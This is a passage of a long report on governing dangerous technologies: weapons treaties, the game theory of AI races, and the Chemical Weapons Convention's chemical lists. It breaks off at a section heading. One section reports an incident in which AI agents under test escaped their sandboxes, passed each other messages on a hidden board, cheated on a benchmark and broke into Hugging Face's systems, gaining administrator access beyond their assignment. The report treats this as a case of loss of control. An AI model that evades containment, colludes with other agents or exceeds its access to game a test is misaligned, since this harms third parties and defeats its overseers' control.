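# Governing dangerous technologies: treaties, institutions and scenarios to mid-century

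## Dangerous technologies and the means of governing them

The international governance of dangerous technologies is the body of rules, organisations and habits through which states try to keep certain inventions from causing mass harm. States outlawed the use of poison gas and germs in war in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but most of the rules and organisations date from after 1945 and the arrival of the atomic bomb. They now extend to chemical and biological weapons, weapons in space, weapons that attack without a human choosing the target and, tentatively, advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the difficulty of governing the newer technologies arises because companies and laboratories hold most of the knowledge, while only states can sign treaties and police their own territory.

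### The technologies and who has them

A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city, and a large exchange could kill hundreds of millions of people through blast, fire, fallout and failed harvests. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The basic physics has been public for decades, but no armed group has built a bomb, mostly because the material is hard to get. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and making either requires industrial facilities that are expensive and hard to hide.

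Chemical weapons poison people, and the number of victims depends on how much agent an attacker can make and spread. Iraqi forces killed as many as 5,000 people, mostly Kurdish civilians, with chemical weapons at Halabja in 1988. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Any state with a chemical industry could make these weapons, and at least one private group has done so on a small scale. The scarce inputs are certain precursor chemicals (the ingredients of the agent) and the skill to handle them.

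*Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines biological weapons as bacteria, viruses or toxins with some means of delivery. A contagious agent multiplies after release, so the amount released does not determine the harm. States ran the large programmes of the past. *Five Emerging Technologies to Act On Now*, a 2024 paper by Graabak, Koomen and Reddel for the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, lists what a maker of dangerous pathogens needs: biological raw material, specialised equipment and expert knowledge. They argue that all three barriers are eroding or already compromised, because companies sell DNA online, smaller machines replace large laboratories and published instructions replace some of the expertise. The cost of reading a genome also fell more than 180,000-fold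 between 2001 and 2022. But reading DNA is different from growing and spreading a pathogen, which Aum Shinrikyo failed to do in the early 1990s despite ample money and trained scientists. The paper's claim that the technical difficulties "barely hold today" is probably too strong, even if the barriers are eroding as it describes.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot makes the decisions, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. Armies are the main users so far. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups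 and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them. Almost none of the inputs are scarce, since airframes, cameras and small processors are on general sale and anyone can copy software.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Possible harms include help with making the weapons above, attacks on computer networks, and systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. Only a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, train such models, because training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and the electricity to run them. Running a trained model takes far less hardware, so other people can use one if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

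### How harm comes about

All of these are dual-use technologies, with both peaceful and harmful uses. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Chlorine purifies drinking water and was a weapon in the First World War. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever finds them first, whether that is the software's owner or an attacker. An outright ban on any of these technologies would therefore also prevent many uses that people want, so most rules try to allow the peaceful uses and prohibit the harmful ones.

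The harm also crosses borders. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout within two days, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Airline passengers can carry a virus between countries, and distance does not slow an attack over the internet. The basic case for international rules is that a country can regulate its own laboratories perfectly and still be harmed by a neighbour's.

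Writers on these risks distinguish between accident, misuse and loss of control. An accident is unintended harm from error or breakdown, such as the 1979 escape of anthrax from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk, which killed more than sixty people. Misuse is deliberate, as in the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Loss of control means that a system follows a course its operators did not choose and cannot promptly stop, although it may be working very well technically. Better procedures reduce accidents, and keeping materials out of the wrong hands limits misuse, but neither does much to prevent loss of control of a system that its lawful owner is running for an ordinary purpose. Until recently, examples of loss of control came mostly from thought experiments and small laboratory demonstrations.

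### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, programs that take many steps on a computer without a person approving each one. Each ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine meant to cut it off from the other models and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got round the isolation, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. An unreleased research model did most of it, under lighter safeguards than OpenAI gives its public products.

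The behaviour had started two months earlier. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal software store, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet through the same store. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. When the store had an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it did not grasp the outage's significance. They closed some holes, rebuilt the store and let the tests resume. By 8 July agents had found a new way to leave each other messages. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

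METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' conduct. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work and handed out assignments. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would produce information for the rest.

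The agents broke in for a petty reason, to do better on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. METR found that many of the agents looking for ways to cheat had been given a task that an error in the test made impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but inferred from a published paper that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the intrusion gained the agents nothing. The two accounts differ slightly on motive. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online, while METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

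Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. The agents had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and, separately, administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They had not accessed OpenAI's customer data.

These events seem better described as a loss of control than as an accident, although ordinary carelessness made it possible. OpenAI had lowered its safeguards for the test, and it argues in the technical report published alongside its summary that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company also concluded the failure was one of alignment (the match between what a system pursues and what its makers intend) as much as security. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising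 that it lay outside their assignment.

The evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, at its invitation, and concentrated on the week ending 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read transcripts too long for people to read, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. METR accepted free computing credits but no payment, and it acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter account of the same inquiry, notes that the agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies were adequate. On those questions, the public has mostly the company's word. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and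 expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

### The instruments

A treaty is a written agreement by which states bind themselves under international law. A government usually signs first and becomes a party only when it ratifies the treaty, formally accepting its duties. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Four states have signed but still not ratified it, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

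A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and creates a decision-making body, leaving specific duties to later protocols. The 1992 climate convention is the best-known example. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has a similar structure, with general terms in a short parent treaty and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. This is partly why talks on autonomous weapons are held there, since a new protocol could be added to the existing ones. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In November 2026 the parties gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal status open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

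Soft law covers declarations, standards and codes that guide states or firms without binding them legally. The wording can look much like a treaty's. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Outer Space* session, Chile's delegate told a UN meeting on space law in April 2026 that the difference lies chiefly in whether the parties intend to be bound and in how they then behave. Argentina told the same meeting that it does not regard the UN's Agenda 2030 development goals as legally binding, which shows how easily a government can step away from such a text. Soft law is attractive because states can adopt it quickly. Seventy-eight countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding American set of principles for space exploration, since 2020. *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer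 Space, lists 17 parties to the Moon Agreement, a binding treaty of 1979, at the start of 2025.

An export control is a national law that requires a firm to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad. Supplier countries often agree on common lists, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for reactor and enrichment equipment. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. National regulation is the wider category of rules a state imposes at home, and treaties apply to private companies mostly through these rules. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, obliges each party to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its own territory. Space law likewise makes states responsible for private launches, so Portugal licenses its spaceport in the Azores and Norway has passed a new space act.

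A regime is the set of rules, bodies and expectations by which states govern one issue. Scholars call several overlapping regimes a regime complex when none ranks above the rest. Outer space is a good example. UNODA's *Outer Space* lists five UN space treaties, along with a nuclear test ban and an environmental-warfare treaty that also apply in space. It also lists yearly General Assembly resolutions since 1981, voluntary guidelines from 2019 and a working group due to run until 2028. A state that dislikes the direction of one forum can take its proposal to another.

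These are the main agreements in force. The year is that of adoption or opening for signature, with entry into force in brackets.

| Agreement | Year | Parties | What it bans | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 (1970) | 191, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by states without them; transfer of such weapons by the five recognised nuclear powers | Yes: International Atomic Energy Agency |
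| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 (1997) | 193 | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons | Yes: Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 (1975) | 189 (UNODA); 190 (SIPRI) | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and transfer of biological and toxin weapons | No |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 1980 (1983) | 128 (Khaama Press) | Through its protocols, bans or limits on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some others | No |
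| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 (1967) | 116 in January 2025 (UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space) | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies; military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies | No |

Nearly every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has never had an inspectorate to check compliance. As the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* explains, a party that suspects another of making germ weapons can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation. The Sverdlovsk plant belonged to a secret weapons programme that the Soviet Union kept up for years after joining the convention, while serving as one of its three official depositaries. Inspections might not have uncovered the programme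 even if the convention had provided for them.

None of the five agreements mentions AI. Existing humanitarian law does apply to autonomous weapons, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a timing problem in governing technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control because few people depend on it and little money is invested in it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries, armies and careers depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favouring choices that are easy to reverse and whose errors show up quickly.

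Lawmaking makes the dilemma worse. Graabak and colleagues observe that durable regulation takes years to design, adopt and enact, and that private developers know more about the technology than the officials who would regulate it. The Hugging Face case shows both halves of the dilemma. It provided evidence about what AI agents can do, but by then their developer already expected others to catch up soon.

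States have sometimes acted early. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed one there, and a 1995 protocol prohibited blinding lasers before any army had fielded them widely. In both cases the harm was easy to imagine and few governments had much to give up, so these successes are more consistent with Collingridge's account than evidence against it. Nuclear weapons are harder for his account to explain, because states failed to control them early despite knowing what they could do. The world knew their effects from August 1945, when only one state had the weapons, but five states had tested their own by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970.

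Planners look to mid-century because a treaty and its institutions can take a decade or more to build and then last for several decades. Rules drafted now would therefore have most of their effect in the 2030s and 2040s. By 2050, both the technology and the balance of power may have changed in ways no one can forecast, so planners test arrangements against scenarios, which are internally consistent accounts of possible futures.

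## Why states race when joint restraint would serve them better

Governments can agree that a technology is dangerous and that they would all be safer if nobody built it, and then all build it anyway, even if none of them is foolish or malicious. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains this with two simple games. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about which game describes them.

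### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose that two states, A and B, must each decide whether to develop a technology at full speed (race) or hold back (restrain). In each cell below, the first number is what the outcome is worth to A and the second is what it is worth to B. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

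If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because even a state certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) wrote that without a central authority, a single round of this game is "fatal to the collective good".

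The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but any of them may leave to chase a hare. The payoffs are the same as in the table above, except that racing alone is now worth 2 instead of 5.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by copying B. Joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, meaning neither state gains by changing course alone. If A believes B will restrain with probability p, A can expect a payoff of 3p from restraint and 1 + p from racing, so it should restrain if p is at least a half. Two states that both want to stop can therefore keep racing because each fears the other will. Reassurance might be enough to stop them, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs by penalizing racing or rewarding restraint.

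To tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, we need to know what a state would do if it were certain that its rival had stopped. Conduct alone often doesn't settle this. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union went on to enlarge its own. The Soviet Union appeared to be exploiting American restraint, as a state in a prisoner's dilemma would. But Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon, and a state in a stag hunt would also keep arming if it expected its rival to cheat.

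Statements are even weaker evidence. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes this to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to pause, and it could endorse a joint pause without committing itself to one.

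The better evidence is about the payoffs: how long a lead lasts, what advantage it gives, and whether a disaster would hit the state that caused it. Fudenberg and Koh derive a test from a model of two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. They compare the proportional gain in profit from pushing the technology slightly further with the added risk of disaster. While the gain is larger, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. Once the risk is larger, it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops. So a race can begin as a plain contest and become a stag hunt as the technology gets more dangerous. They think the model may also apply to states.

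*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt. Two states decide whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. A safe win is worth 1, and a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on a judgement informed by surveys of researchers. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build the system, the formulas give a prisoner's dilemma if both states put the harm from a catastrophe below about 1.6 on the same scale, and a stag hunt if they put it between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above that, each state would pause even if the other raced. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors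 are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In some races, both sides may prefer racing to joint restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1, so in any single round both prefer to be unsafe together. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 in total, while two unsafe players can expect 68 before allowing for the chance that accumulated risk wipes them out. Joint safety is the better outcome only if that chance is above about 13 per cent. A government that thinks the risk is below its own equivalent threshold will not see joint restraint as better, so it has no reason to want a treaty.

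### Repetition and detection

States deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats today can be punished later. Suppose that A and B play the prisoner's dilemma above every year, and that each holds back until it sees the other race, and then races every year after that. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a government gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. It will be low if ministers expect to be out of office soon, or if they think the arrangement will collapse anyway.

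Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 in the first year and 1 in every year after that, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Now suppose that cheating goes undetected for three years. The cheating state collects the payoff of 5 three times before the other state responds, so the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5. The discount factor must be at least 0.5^(1/3), or about 0.79. With a ten-year lag, it must be at least about 0.93.

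For restraint to hold, the victim must detect cheating before the cheat discounts future payoffs by half. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 will stick to the deal even if it could cheat unseen for six years, while one with a discount factor of 0.7 will do so only if detection takes no more than a year. Faster detection has much the same effect as greater patience, which nobody can impose on a foreign government. If cheating alone were worth 9 instead of 5, the minimum discount factor would rise to 0.75 with prompt detection and 0.91 with a three-year lag. Detection makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium however patient the two states are.

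The simple game is also too optimistic in assuming that a cheat loses its advantage once discovered. In a technology race, the cheat keeps what it has built. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop, up to a top speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate g. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge. A firm that sprints undetected for a period L, while its rival keeps pace with safety knowledge, gains a lead of L × (1 − g). If the rival then sprints too, that lead is permanent.

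How much detection helps depends on the level of risk. If the risk is low, no amount of monitoring makes joint pacing an equilibrium, and if it is high enough, the firms can sustain pacing at any detection lag. Between those levels, they can sustain it only if the lag is below a certain threshold, and racing remains an equilibrium too. In one worked example, a leader that slows down against a rival who never will gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. The difference is about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to deter the leader from slowing down first.

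Somewhat faster detection can even make things worse. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, where stopping is irreversible, very slow detection allows an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But when the firms have middling trust in each other's rationality, a modest improvement in detection reduces what each firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and this can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early. Still faster detection restores it. These results are theoretical and the numbers illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate how many months of detection delay an AI agreement could survive. The finding that shorter lags help or do no harm, except where trust is middling, is fairly robust. Monitoring also reveals secrets that a state may have good reasons to keep.

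### Whose effort counts

Two-player games leave out how states' separate efforts add up, which matters once many states are involved. Barrett's distinction concerns global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped pay for them. His examples in Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) include deflecting asteroids, eradicating polio and limiting climate change.

Deflecting an asteroid with a spacecraft depends only on the best single effort, because one capable country can protect everyone. If the asteroid is big enough, that country would gain even by acting alone, and the dispute is over who pays.

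Polio eradication depends on the least able or least willing government, because the virus can return from any country where it still circulates. Once all the other countries have vaccinated, the last one usually has good reason to do so too, so the problem resembles a stag hunt. Rich countries also have a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones.

Cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations is an example of a problem that depends on countries' total effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Each country bears the whole cost of its own cuts but receives a small part of the benefit, which makes the situation close to a prisoner's dilemma with nearly two hundred players.

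Dangerous technologies pose more than one kind of cooperation problem. Screening orders for synthetic DNA depends on the least careful company, since a customer whom one company turns away can try another. One good laboratory might be enough to invent a reliable method of controlling advanced AI, but the method would protect people only if every developer capable of causing a disaster used it. Restraint in developing the most advanced AI also depends on the least restrained developer, though for now there are few developers. That makes agreement easier than it is on climate change, but a single defection could do far more damage.

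### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races starts from. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

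A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, so when µ is large, a team gains little by cutting them.

The equilibrium is easiest to derive when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in races that it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

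s = µ/(en),

and if µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
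| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do too. The exception to the effect of extra teams is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

The surprising result is that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the hostility between teams, so it cuts more corners when its rival is close. If hostility is low and skill matters little, however, making capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

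The 2013 result on knowledge is the least likely to hold outside the model, because each team in the model chooses its safety level once and nobody can respond. In the repeated game, and in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, mutual restraint is possible because each side can see what its rival does. The two findings are compatible, since knowing that a rival is close behind tempts a leader to hurry, while seeing that the rival has slowed down gives the leader a reason to slow down too. Still, the 2013 result is a poor argument for secrecy between states that are trying to reach an agreement.

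The payoffs are questionable as well. Since e cannot exceed 1, a disaster in the model is never worse than losing to the most hated rival, even if the disaster is human extinction. Roussel and colleagues drop this limit and so get a stag hunt and outcomes where both states pause. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, and only at the finishing line. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a company's internal test, before the race had finished.

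The model assumes that coming first is what counts, but in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that it would be decisive. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking.) A country slightly behind might still be able to defend itself. It could also steal the leader's AI model, train its own on the leader's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. But if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one, and they accept that the question is open. A smaller advantage from coming first would lower the effective e and make the race safer.

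Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several of these simplifications and suggest refinements, such as a dynamic process and different levels of enmity between teams. The results on hostility and the closeness of the race seem likely to hold in a more realistic model, but the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts.

### Barriers outside the models

The models treat a state as a single player that could sign an agreement as soon as the payoffs were right. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes the geopolitical and institutional barriers that face even governments that want an agreement.

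States struggle to agree on restraint partly because no authority sits above them, so each is unsure what the others intend and whether anyone will enforce a deal. AI makes this worse because governments see it as a source of both economic and military advantage. The United States restricted chip exports to hold back Chinese AI, China used industrial policy to strengthen its own firms, and the European Union tried to rely less on foreign technology. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate complained that the American export controls were undermining the prospects for cooperation. Roberts and colleagues add that talk of an "arms race" has itself damaged trust, and that some people in the industry used such talk to ask for more public money and less regulation at home.

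International organisations could reduce such mistrust, but they have more members and harder problems than their founders planned for, and their mandates overlap. At least four bodies write technical standards for AI, so a company can choose the one it prefers. Vague principles also hide disagreement. Every G20 government endorsed fairness in AI, which in the EU has meant prohibitions on facial recognition, while China permits tools that recognise ethnicity. Fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with the organisation to apply its policy tools, and the rest faced no consequences.

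Roberts and colleagues conclude that governments should strengthen the existing regime complex rather than try to create a powerful central agency. I find their diagnosis of the problem more convincing than this recommendation. They observe that the ability to build and regulate advanced AI is so concentrated that agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to deal with the main risks. Geopolitical barriers matter most for those risks, and better coordination among standards bodies would do little to lower those barriers.

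### Is the race a belief?

Talk of a race may damage trust, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such talk partly creates the race. They first set out the case for racing: AGI could give whoever controls it lasting dominance, an authoritarian state might get there first, building it earlier would bring its benefits sooner, and safety researchers need powerful models to study. On that view, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for restraining alone. They then lower the payoff for joint racing to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because dominance is doubtful.

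Racing alone now brings a state only as much as joint restraint, so a state that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to race. But it has no reason to hold back either, since racing is never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races. The situation is a stag hunt only if joint restraint is better than racing alone, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need their further claim that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

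They also argue that racing is self-fulfilling, because a state that races persuades its rival that it must race too. In July 2025 they denied that a race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had published weights. That evidence is now dated. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported him, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Company heads would probably not ask for a slower pace if nobody were racing, though their support also suggests that opinions about the race can shift.

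Roussel and colleagues think the belief that matters most is how much harm losing control would do, and that this perceived harm is rising. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the government safety institutes that followed, but these are thin evidence of what governments would give up. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

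The counter-reply is that a leading state gains from staying ahead, whatever it believes about its rivals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. Any state that pauses while the other continues becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum. This conclusion follows easily because the formula has no term for disaster. The paper justifies this omission by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a later one, which in effect assumes that governments discount the future heavily. Elections every few years make that plausible for some governments.

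It is less clear whether the leader is the main obstacle. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard more willing to race, and the race experiment identified falling behind as the cause of unsafe development. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a leader whose technology is far ahead of safety never stops, because its profits keep growing with its capability and slowing down would sacrifice its lead. The disagreement is over whether AI is a prize won once or an advantage that keeps growing with capability. If it is the latter, the leader would stop only if it believed the next step was dangerous to itself, even if it knew that its rival would hold back.

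## What a treaty restricts: materials, uses and capabilities

Governments that want to restrict a technology together must agree on exactly what the restriction covers. They can ban listed items, ban a purpose, limit the quantity of an input, or ban anything that reaches a given level of performance in a test. Each method misses some things, and some go out of date much faster than others, which matters for rules meant to last until 2050.

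### Lists and purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a purpose test, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, with a list. Article II defines all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities held must also fit the permitted purposes. These include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

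The criterion covers chlorine, which is on none of the convention's lists because industry uses enormous amounts of it. A cylinder of chlorine that is lawful at a waterworks becomes a chemical weapon when it is dropped from a helicopter. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had used chlorine this way at Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The condition about quantities lets other states challenge the size of a stockpile as well as its intended use. A laboratory may need a few grams of the poison ricin for research, but a government would struggle to explain holding half a tonne.

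The lists, called Schedules, set out which chemicals states must declare and inspectors may check. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin that have little or no peaceful use, Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, and Schedule 2 lies between them. The limits are strictest for Schedule 1. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total and, as the WTO's *International export regulations and control* explains, may transfer them only to other parties. One entry can cover a family of molecules. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, from India's authority for the convention, counts 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023.

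A factory inspector can apply a list without guessing at anyone's intentions. But a weapon-maker can also use the list to see which chemicals to avoid, and governments are slow to change it. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how this happened with the novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had reportedly developed during the Cold War. The Schedules had not changed since 1997, although accounts of these agents had been public for years. In March 2018, someone used a novichok to poison a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England.

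The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of molecules to the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex. The definitions were so broad that even a partial count found about 300 billion structures that fit them. Russia objected at first and proposed much narrower versions of the two families, covering seven molecules in total, along with some other chemicals. In November 2019, states adopted the three countries' proposal and most of Russia's. This was the first update in the annex's history, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack (OPCW, 2020).

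That August, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok-type agent. It shared structural features with two of the new entries but fell under neither. Using it was still illegal, because the general-purpose criterion covers any poison intended to harm people. The gap in the list affected only which chemicals states had to declare and open to routine checks. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. He also reports that governments worried that discussing the structures would spread dangerous knowledge, and that officials who aren't chemists find it hard to tell whether a molecule belongs to a listed family.

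A purpose test goes out of date more slowly, but states can dispute what the permitted purposes cover. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, police may use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), the OPCW has found evidence of repeated use of such agents in the war in Ukraine. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic related to fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement. The convention's members did not decide until 2021, by a majority vote, that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with the law-enforcement exception.

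### The Biological Weapons Convention's purpose test

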